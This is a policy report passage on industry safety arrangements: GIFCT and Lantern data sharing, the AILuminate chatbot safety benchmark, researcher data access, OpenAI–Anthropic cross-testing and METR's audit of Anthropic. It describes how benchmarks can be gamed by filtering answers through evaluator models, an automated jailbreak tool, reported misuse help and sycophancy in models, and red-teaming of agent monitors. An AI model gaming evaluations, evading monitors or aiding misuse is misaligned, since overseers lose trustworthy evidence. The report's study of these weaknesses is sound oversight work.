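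CDT's *Civil society letter to Nick Rasmussen GIFCT* (2020) raised campaign groups' early concern that the database would keep growing in scope. It also criticised a persistent lack of transparency and warned that governments' seats on GIFCT's advisory committee could lead to censorship outside the law. The database at first covered only groups on a UN sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIS, but GIFCT added attackers' own recordings in 2019 and later their manifestos and branded propaganda.

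Growth was partly justified, because a list limited to al-Qaida and ISIS omits far-right killers. In *Human Rights Assessment*, Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) criticised the whole field for its disproportionate focus on Islamist material and recommended defining terrorist content by behaviour instead of by group.

The main outside review of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an assessment by BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. GIFCT paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. It made 47 recommendations and pointed out that only companies held decision-making power. But it dealt mostly with GIFCT's future and excluded what member companies did with the hashes, which is where most wrongful removals would occur.

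In 2024, researchers from START, a US terrorism research centre, led a review of the database. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that the review produced recommendations on accuracy and transparency for GIFCT to implement in 2025. The review drew on sessions with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT does not mention any check of sample hashes against the original files, which an audit of accuracy would need.

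### Lantern

Companies use Lantern to share information about child sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched the programme in 2023 because offenders often meet children on one service and move them to another. Thirty-one companies had enrolled by the end of 2025, including three financial institutions.

A company that finds abuse on its platform reviews the case by hand, acts on it and then uploads a "signal", which may be a hash, a web address, a keyword or account details. Each recipient has to investigate for itself before acting. In one case Meta shared signals from a police investigation into abuse material, and the payments company Block used them to find 18 connected Cash App accounts. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, the payments from these accounts would have been hard to connect with abuse without Meta's information. A programme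 naturally publishes its successes, so its totals are a better guide than individual cases.

Companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025: 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes, 32,729 keywords and AI prompts, and 6,941 pieces of account information. The table shows what recipients reported doing as a result, not counting any action by the company that sent the signal. The 2024 figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

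| Recipients acted against | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Action against accounts fell by more than two-thirds, although more companies reported their results in 2025. The Tech Coalition treats the figures as a minimum and warns against reading much into such changes, because reporting is voluntary and companies keep changing how they count. But it concedes that some signals are out of date by the time they arrive and that companies are sharing less account information than before.

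The published numbers also contain small errors. The 2025 report gives the number of accounts as 31,504 in one place and 31,485 in another, and the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, a summary page, swaps the figures for content and web addresses. Outsiders could notice these errors only because the Tech Coalition publishes its figures.

Mistakes in Lantern can do more damage than a wrongly removed video. BSR, which examined the scheme before its launch, warned in its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* that a signal loses context as it passes between companies, and that a person whom several companies wrongly suspect may lose access to many online services at once. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, some because their retention period had ended. The Tech Coalition does not report how many were errors.

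Lantern has stricter published rules than the Frontier Model Forum's channel. Companies must complete training and a compliance review every year to remain in good standing. According to BSR, they may not accept signals from governments, and they must disclose any government request for access within 14 days.

BSR says its assessment is not an audit, and it recommended that the Tech Coalition look into third-party audits and access for trusted researchers. The 2025 report describes two more BSR reviews, one on AI-generated material and one on the financial companies, but no independent audit of the signals. Meta, one of the largest participants, hosts the database free of charge, and the Tech Coalition decides who can access it.

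### Secrecy and outside checks

Some of this secrecy is necessary, and not only for jailbreaks. An offender who knew which keywords Lantern tracks would stop using them. BSR adds that openness may discourage companies from joining by exposing them to legal scrutiny, and may attract governments that want users' data. Companies that give information to a public agency also risk having it made public later, and Meserole asked Congress to clarify when that could happen.

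These reasons apply much more to the contents of a warning than to the number of warnings. GIFCT and Lantern both publish yearly totals, even though the terrorists and child abusers they deal with have every reason to study them. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so a detailed breakdown might reveal which company had a bad year. A single annual total, with the typical time taken to share a problem after discovering it and to fix one after receiving a warning, would reveal very little about any one member.

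Totals cannot show whether the warnings are accurate. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarises a discussion of these systems, calls for reporting on how operators handle errors, for independent oversight and for a way to challenge wrongful decisions. It also records one participant's view that refusing to use shared databases probably poses greater human rights risks than using them.

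BSR suggests giving the public some information and a selected group of outsiders more. That group could include an external auditor, bound to secrecy, who would compare a random sample of GIFCT's hashes with the original files, provided companies kept them long enough. If 300 hashes all proved correct, the auditor could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the eligible hashes were wrong. (The usual shortcut is to divide three by the sample size.) In a database of 2.3 million, that would still allow for up to 23,000 mistakes, but it would be a far firmer limit than feedback on 2% of the hashes can give.

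An auditor could take 20 jailbreaks that members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared and try them on every member's current models a month later. The auditor would publish how many still worked and keep the jailbreaks secret. This would test whether a warning from one company leads to a defence at another, which the Forum's updates do not cover.

An audit of a sample may miss the case of a user who was wrongly blocked. Each company would therefore have to tell users when a shared warning contributed to their ban, unless this would endanger an investigation. It would also have to let a human reviewer reconsider the ban. If the ban proved wrong, the company would have to send a correction through the same channel as the original warning, or the other companies would keep acting on the mistake.

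## AILuminate: a safety test built by an industry consortium

AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to harmful requests. Its grades for named products are public, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has published no assessment of any member. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the test on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Some companies helped design the test that grades their products.

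### Who pays for MLCommons and who votes

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for machine-learning systems that began in 2018. It became a separate organisation in 2020, and most of its working groups still deal with speed, data or basic research. It has more than 125 members, made up of technology companies, academics and researchers, according to MLCommons' *Our Members*. AI Risk and Reliability, the working group behind AILuminate, is also open to people whose employers are not members.

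Like the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons is a business association under US tax law. Before its fees rose in June 2025, a large company paid $90,000 to join and $90,000 a year in dues, while a small one paid $18,000 for each (MLCommons' *Get Involved*). Academics join free. Income grew from $1.4 million in 2020 to $7.8 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*. The tax filing lists over 96% of the 2024 total under programme services, presumably mostly dues and fees. One large company's yearly dues were then little more than 1% of income, so MLCommons could afford to lose a member. But some companies also sponsor AILuminate and may matter more to its budget.

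Companies and university faculty can vote, but charities and government bodies can join only as non-voting observers, who pay the same dues as companies of their size. Campaign groups therefore have less formal power here than at the Partnership on AI, where half the board comes from outside the companies.

The board has nine voting directors, according to the 2024 tax filing on Siviq. *AILuminate*, the test's technical paper (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), describes the board as balanced between academia, small companies and large ones. It lists Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, as working at Google. The paper's three chairs are Mattson and two academics, one at Stanford and one at TU Eindhoven. The working group chose the hazards and other parts of the design by consensus.

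MLCommons reports its membership to the US authorities to reduce its antitrust risk, under a law that limits what plaintiffs can recover from joint research ventures. The Department of Justice published the latest notice of its membership after a filing in January 2026.

### Hazards and prompts

The test covers 12 hazards in three groups.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
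| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice |

For most of the crime and weapons categories, a chatbot may describe the subject but may not enable, encourage or endorse the harm. For example, it could explain what nerve gas does to the body, but not how to make it. The contextual hazards depend on the product, since sexual content acceptable in one service would be unacceptable in an app for children. Medical, legal, financial and election advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong.

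MLCommons paid outside suppliers to write the prompts. It considered more than 25 candidates, invited six to submit full proposals and chose three. These suppliers had to write new prompts, divided evenly among the hazards and between two kinds of user, one who asks directly for something harmful and one who knows a few simple tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. Fifteen volunteers then checked samples of the prompts for realism.

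The English test has 24,000 prompts, which MLCommons divided at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers cannot train their models on it. It also holds prompts in reserve. A model that did much better on old prompts than on fresh ones might have seen the old ones in training.

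### How evaluator models label the answers

An official test works in this order:

1. MLCommons sends the hidden prompts to the chatbot and records its answers.
2. Several evaluator models label each answer as safe or unsafe.
3. A secret rule combines their labels into one verdict.
4. Software calculates the percentage of unsafe answers and compares it with a reference system.

People check a small share of the answers. Having them read all 12,000 would be more accurate, but slower and harder to repeat consistently. Using several evaluator models reduces the risk that scores will be biased towards products from one evaluator's developer.

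To train the evaluators, MLCommons hired two companies to label sample answers by hand. Three people judged each answer, and the majority decided. MLCommons also adjusted how the evaluators treat doubtful cases, using a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the evaluator gives to each label, and the sum runs over "safe" and "unsafe". With natural logarithms, an evaluator that is 99% sure of its label has an entropy of about 0.06, while one that is 60% sure has about 0.67. Labels with low entropy are more likely to be right. MLCommons could, for instance, count uncertain cases as unsafe, which would catch more harmful answers but also flag more harmless ones.

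MLCommons does not disclose which evaluator models it uses or how it combines them. A developer with access to these models could use them to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot was not completely safe.

### From answers to a grade

The reference system comes from "accessible" models, meaning those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their two scores. The grades then follow from the ratio between the tested system's unsafe rate and the reference rate:

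| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1,200 of the 12,000 hidden prompts, a rate of 10%. If the reference rate is 15.4%, the figure implied by the grade boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft of a related test, then the chatbot's rate is about 0.65 times the reference and it gets Good. It could give no more than 924 unsafe answers to get Very Good, and no more than 12 to get Excellent.

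Grades therefore depend heavily on how safe the reference system is. In MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a draft report on one anonymous system, the grade boundaries for indiscriminate weapons imply that the reference system gave unsafe answers to about 60% of the Chinese prompts. A chatbot that failed on 29% of them would still be graded Very Good, and one that failed on all of them would be graded Fair, because its failure rate would be only 1.7 times the reference system's. MLCommons warned that these scores were still changing, but the same formula produces the official grades.

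### Published results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English grades for 15 systems, all from 2024:

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, and two Mistral models with output moderation |
| Fair | The same two Mistral models without it |
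| Poor | OLMo 7B |

The Mistral results are perhaps the most useful to a customer, because they show that filtering the output can raise a product by a whole grade. Google's small open model, Gemma, did better than its much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so size mattered less than one might expect. OLMo's grade is no surprise, since it is an older model from a nonprofit that MLCommons included to show how hard the test is for a system with less safety training.

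### How often the evaluators are wrong

Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty in the grades. Chance in the selection of prompts should move a score of 10% by only about half a percentage point either way, if the 12,000 prompts are independent. MLCommons designed the evaluators to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. The technical paper does not state either error rate in its text. It also contradicts itself, because an appendix lists a low rate of false alarms among the test's safeguards.

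Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference system largely corrects for this bias, since the same evaluators judge it too. The correction is only partial, as another invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot really gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and the reference system 4%. The true ratio is 0.5, which earns Very Good. If the evaluators flag every unsafe answer but also a tenth of the safe ones, the measured rates become 11.8% and 13.6%. The ratio rises to 0.87 and the grade falls to Good. A chatbot that never gave an unsafe answer would have a measured rate of 10% and also get Good.

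The real error rate is probably lower, especially for flat refusals, which are easy to recognise. But false alarms push every system's ratio towards 1, and even a 0.2% false-alarm rate would prevent any system from being graded Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span more than one grade, so a customer should not give much weight to the difference between Good and Very Good.

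MLCommons could settle much of this, and still keep the prompts secret, by letting an external auditor relabel a random sample of answers and publish both error rates.

### What a good grade does not show

AILuminate measures whether a chatbot refuses or answers safely, not what the underlying model can do. A model could decline every question about biological weapons and still have the expert knowledge of viruses that the Virology Capabilities Test measures. Anyone who gets past the refusals can access that knowledge.

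Getting past a model's safeguards may not take long. PRISM Eval, a company that worked on the project, built a tool that revises its prompts based on how a particular model responds. In a preliminary study, the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The standard test does not include expert attackers. MLCommons has since drafted a separate jailbreak test and tried it on 39 systems, 35 of which got a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws the same contrast between normal conditions and deliberate attack.

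Each AILuminate test conversation has one prompt and one answer, so the test would miss problems that develop over several exchanges. In real use, someone who is refused can rephrase the question or approach the subject gradually over an hour. A chatbot might also encourage a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs over several weeks without giving any answer that looks unsafe by itself.

AILuminate also does not cover AI agents, which can do harm through actions as well as words. An agent that deletes a company's files might describe the deletion in harmless language. MLCommons promised a timetable for testing agents in 2025, and in May 2026 a working group was still developing the standard (MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*).

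The test does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would do very well. MLCommons cautions on its French results page that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal problems but cannot establish that a chatbot is safe.

### Companies that help to write their own test

People from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI have taken part in the working group. Their knowledge of how people misuse chatbots and where existing tests fail is useful. But a company could get better grades without cheating if it can influence what the test covers and how strict the grading is.

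MLCommons' FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, answers this concern by citing the directors' legal duties to the organisation, the open design process and the use of outside prompt writers. MLCommons also believes there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. This is hard to accept, because a better grade could win customers, and MLCommons' own rules against tuning a product to the test imply that some companies will be tempted.

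Hiring outside prompt writers and keeping the prompts secret makes it harder for a company to favour its own product. Academics can vote and lead the work. The published method lets outsiders find weaknesses, such as those in the grading formula. MLCommons also limits when companies can take the official test, so they cannot repeat it until they get a good result.

Other safeguards have gaps. When MLCommons tests a product over the internet, the hidden prompts pass through the developer's or a hosting company's servers, and MLCommons has to trust that nobody records them. Developers can also run a practice test that uses the real evaluators and shows how they classify individual answers. A developer who ran it enough times could learn a good deal about which answers the secret evaluators score well.

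The choice of reference system creates a subtler conflict of interest. The small open models with good English grades came from Google, Meta and Microsoft, so one of the companies under test probably made the reference system. The grading scale also ensures that at least two accessible models get Good or better, however unsafe they are in absolute terms. MLCommons has a reasonable defence, because customers can only choose among products that exist. There is no sign that any company skewed the rules in its own favour, and Google and OpenAI did not get the top grades for their flagship models.

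Companies can also keep their systems out of the results. MLCommons lists three systems, one each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for the French results but do not appear because their developers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the grades. It gives the same list for its draft Chinese test. NVIDIA is on the list even though the technical paper's first author works there. Naming the missing systems lets customers ask why they are missing, but companies that expect bad grades have the most reason to withdraw, so the published results may look better than the market as a whole.

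Some of the strongest criticism comes from people close to the project. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of the 2024 trial version found flaws while building it that could give users a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix these flaws for the first full version, and many more came to light in the following months. Ghosh and colleagues add that the rules follow US cultural norms and that MLCommons held no public comment period, which would have given people outside the working group a say.

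### Versions and uses in 2025 and 2026

MLCommons added French to AILuminate in February 2025 at the Paris AI Action Summit and promised that Chinese and Hindi would follow later that year (TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*). In June 2026, it still described both as in development, although it had published draft Chinese results for anonymous systems. MLCommons's partners include the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency, and the Indian trade association Nasscom.

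By May 2026 MLCommons had tested 109 models across the whole family of tests. That total is of limited use to customers, because the draft jailbreak and Chinese tests do not name the systems. The September 2025 list of named English grades contains none of the frontier models on sale in late 2026. A grade for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is little guide to its successors, and MLCommons treats a system as a different one after any change to its settings or safeguards.

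The test has nevertheless gained some official recognition. The OECD lists it in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*), though the listing does not oblige anyone to take the test. By September 2026, MLCommons also had a working group on financial services (MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone*).

### What a company can lose

MLCommons sees a product's answers but not its code, training data or internal test results. It publishes the grades for each hazard but does not tell the developer which hidden prompts its product failed. Keeping the prompts secret protects the test but makes a grade hard to challenge, since the developer has to rely on MLCommons to investigate.

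A company that advertises its grade must sell the same system that MLCommons tested, with the same safeguards and instructions. It must also label results from old versions as obsolete. If it breaks these rules or tunes its product to the test, MLCommons can restrict its use of the AILuminate name, correct the record publicly or ban the product permanently. These penalties protect the test's reputation, but a banned product could remain on sale.

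A Poor grade carries no penalty. Its effect depends on whether customers refuse to buy products without a recent grade, or whether a public authority or standards body requires a test before release. Either approach would require grades for current models.

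## Company data opened to outside researchers and evaluators

MLCommons has access only to a chatbot's answers. Researchers who work with a company's internal records can study things that no outside test would show, such as how quickly its unreleased models are improving, but they depend on the company to hand over the right records. Facebook opened its data to academics before AI developers tried anything similar, and its two partnerships ran into problems that have since come up again in AI.

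### Social Science One

In March 2018 news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. A month later Facebook agreed to give academics data for research on social media and elections. Two political scientists, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, set up Social Science One to run the scheme. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, academics would choose the projects, and Facebook would have no right to approve papers before publication.

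These terms protected the researchers' income and their conclusions, but gave them no way to make Facebook provide the data. The company had promised records on almost every web link that users shared publicly, including how many people saw and clicked each one. Its staff then struggled to release the data without breaking privacy law. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. In February 2020, 22 months after the announcement, Facebook released the main dataset, which covered about 38 million links.

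To protect users, Facebook added random noise to the figures, a technique called differential privacy. Researchers could still study popular links well, but the noise made obscure ones very hard to study. If it typically moved a count by 2,000 views, a link with 500,000 views would look much the same, while one with 1,000 might appear to have 3,000 or −1,000.

Researchers knew about the noise in the data, but they used the data for more than a year without knowing that it left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings the company could not identify. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted the omission and apologised. The missing people were probably less interested in politics than the rest, so a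 study of partisan news could easily have overstated how much of it the average user saw.

Giglietto could find the error only because Facebook had separately published figures to compare with the data. Nobody outside the company could inspect the original records.

### The 2020 election studies

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced a second partnership in August 2020 to examine how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside academics, who worked with Meta's researchers.

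For three months around the 2020 US election, Meta changed what consenting Facebook users saw in their feeds. One experiment, with more than 23,000 users, compared the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Another removed reshared posts, and another reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Surveys found no measurable effect on political polarisation from any of these changes. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023.

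The academics registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder for either side to pick convenient results later. Meta funded the research but did not pay the academics. Its employees handled the raw data because records of individual users could not leave the company. The academics had final say over the text. Meta could check a paper for privacy and legal problems but could not block a finding it disliked.

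Michael Wagner, a professor of mass communications at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, followed the project as an independent observer. According to a Tech Policy Press interview, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described the researchers' freedom as "independence by permission" and did not think the project was a model for future work. He found flaws in the process but thought Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to the university's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*.

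A company can keep every promise it makes to outside researchers and still decide whether a study happens, which products it covers and when it ends. The outside researchers could also ask only for data they knew existed, and Meta's own researchers knew its systems far better than the outsiders did.

The feed experiment had found that people saw more content from untrustworthy sources when the newest posts came first than when Facebook's algorithm ordered the feed. But Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and the academics had no control over these changes. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued in *Science* that the changes had made the usual feed look better at protecting users from misinformation than it normally was.

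Suppose, for example, that seven of every 100 posts in the newest-first feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with six in the usual feed. If emergency measures cut the usual feed's number to four, the experiment would find a gap of three posts, when the gap is normally one.

The researchers stood by their results, replying that they had compared the two feeds as they were at the time and that their paper had cautioned against assuming the same results under other conditions. This is a fair defence of the measurement, and the critics were mainly concerned with how people would interpret it. *Science* published the exchange but did not correct the paper. Researchers cannot stop a company from changing a live product while they study it, so the terms of access should at least require the company to tell them promptly when it does.

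### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, without involving third parties. Both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

The models were already on sale, so an independent researcher could have run similar prompts on most of them. But the two companies switched off some of the safeguards around them, such as filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers, so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Each company also had in-house tests and staff who had spent years looking for faults in its own models. Neither got the other's training data or unreleased models.

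According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic looked for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users even when they are wrong), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It also tested whether a model could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI tested, among other things, how well Claude models followed their instructions, resisted jailbreaks and avoided making things up.

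Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model, but both found weaknesses. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. In OpenAI's tests of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often but made more mistakes. A customer could reasonably prefer either, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

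A rival has the skill to find faults and little reason to overlook them, but it has some reason to be careful because the company it is testing is about to publish a report on the rival's own products. A company's models may also do better on that company's tests, because it used those tests while developing them. Comparisons between the two companies are therefore weaker evidence than the individual faults each tester found.

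The results also became dated quickly. By the time they were published, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which it said showed less sycophancy and other improvements. For the exercise to inform a decision about release, the companies would have to test each other's models before launch, which would mean revealing unfinished products to their closest competitor. They could more easily give that access to a nonprofit that sells no models.

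### METR's question and the evidence it saw

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models for most of the large US developers. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it studied Anthropic from the inside to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI itself, and whether anything would soon stop it. The answers matter because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than its own safety work.

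METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw:

- test scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- figures on computing power and on the efficiency of training
- internal surveys, and records of how much code staff wrote and how much they spent on AI agents
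- documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic also made available to METR two researchers who knew the subject well, but it withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test scores for them.

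### How METR reached its estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

Readers can examine only the part of the evidence that comes from an index combining many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic has its own version. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

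METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

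Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With only the public models, thezvi explains, one could argue that there had been a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change of pace. Including the internal models made that reading much less plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which no outsider could have established from product launches.

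METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

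Employees thought AI had helped them far more than the index suggests. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would be compatible with a doubling of the overall pace. If an experiment takes five days of coding and five days of waiting for a training run, coding 12 times faster shortens it from ten days to about 5.4, which is less than a twofold speedup.

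METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would slow Anthropic down within a year. It acknowledged that it might have missed such a limit, because its view had changed several times as it learned more details.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data METR saw and its analysis of possible limits on further progress. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It used this right fully and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

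Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR replied that the public now had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

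The safety argument has some force, because a precise account of which methods had saved the most time would help every competitor. But Anthropic would also want to keep those pages secret if it cared only about profit, so outsiders cannot tell how much it cut for safety. It was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time, which could have encouraged it to disclose either more or less, because news of rapid progress can attract investors but also alarm regulators.

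Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had objected to this kind of arrangement in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Auditors in most fields check a company's claims against an accepted standard. Cotra argues that research on losing control of AI has no such standard, and that companies do not make claims precise enough to check. In Cotra's view, if evaluators see the evidence in private and publish only a verdict, other researchers cannot criticise their methods, and the field will take longer to develop standards.

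Even without full publication, a second group of evaluators could read the uncut report and say whether they reached the same conclusions as METR, or Anthropic could give it to CAISI. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company. Any of these would test METR's judgement without giving competitors the road map. The disagreement within METR's team is a good reason for a second reading.

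### METR's criticism of the August risk report

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in published risk reports. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 report that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible.

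METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of that figure, but most readers would imagine a lower one. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

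In May, METR (2026) had been blunter about Anthropic's previous report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. The report had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall danger.

Three months after that criticism, Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. That access is some of the best evidence that METR can disagree with the company and still be invited back. It is only one case, though, and METR had agreed with Anthropic that the danger from its current models was low. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of Anthropic's willingness to invite METR back.

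### Terms of access compared

The table compares the four arrangements.

| | Social Science One | 2020 election studies | Mutual tests, 2025 | METR's assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picked the question | Academics, within the data on offer | Academics and Meta together | Each tester | METR, within a scope agreed with Anthropic |
| Who held the data | Facebook | Meta | Each tester held its own results | Anthropic |
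| Who could cut the text | Nobody at Facebook | Meta, on privacy and legal grounds | Each company published its own report | Anthropic could remove anything non-public |
| Who paid | Foundations | Meta paid the costs, but not the academics | Presumably each company for its own tests | METR's donors |

Of these schemes, Social Science One gave the company, Facebook, the least say over publication, but it also had the worst data. Freedom to publish is of limited use to researchers who can't check the data they receive. METR had nearly the opposite problem, since it had excellent evidence but could show readers very little of it.

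In all four cases the company could have refused or ended the access. In early August 2025, weeks before the two companies published their test results, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude because it thought OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, which was a reasonable exception but one it was free not to make.

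The companies have less financial influence over METR than over the Frontier Model Forum. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months. That is more than 20 times the Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025, although the money may have to last several years. But companies give METR free use of their models, which it needs for both its evaluations and its other research. An evaluator that lost every developer's goodwill could still pay its staff but might have no models to evaluate.

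Companies also worry about what an evaluator might leak. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds secrets from several rivals is an attractive target, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep their most valuable records on their own computers.

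### Evaluators inside the company

For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each company received a private report and then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR staff have also spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents for misbehaviour. METR staff and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same for three weeks at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses in both companies' systems.

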